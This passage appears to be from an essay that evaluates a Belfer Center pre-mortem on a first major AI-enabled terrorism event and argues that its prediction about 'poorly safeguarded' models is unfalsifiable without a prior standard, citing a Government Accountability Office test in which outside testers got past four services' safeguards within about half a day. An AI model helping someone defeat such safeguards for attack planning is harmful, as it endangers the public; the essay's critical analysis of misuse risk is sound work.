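A better test may come from predictions made before the event. On 15 October 2026 the Belfer Center, Harvard's research centre for international affairs, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI might happen. Juelich and the computer scientist Stephen Casper are co-authors.

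In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Casper about the findings. The paper counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model that is "poorly safeguarded".

This groups weakly guarded closed models with open ones and separates only well-guarded closed models, which is much closer to a ranking by difficulty of exclusion than to the division between open and closed. An attack using a well-guarded hosted model would count against the prediction. But after a disaster almost everyone will call the safeguards poor, so the prediction could fit any outcome. It needs a standard for safeguards set in advance, such as how many hours outside testers take to get the harmful use in question.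 If holding out for half a day counts as poor, all four services in the Government Accountability Office's test were poorly safeguarded in May 2026, and the prediction ruled out very little.
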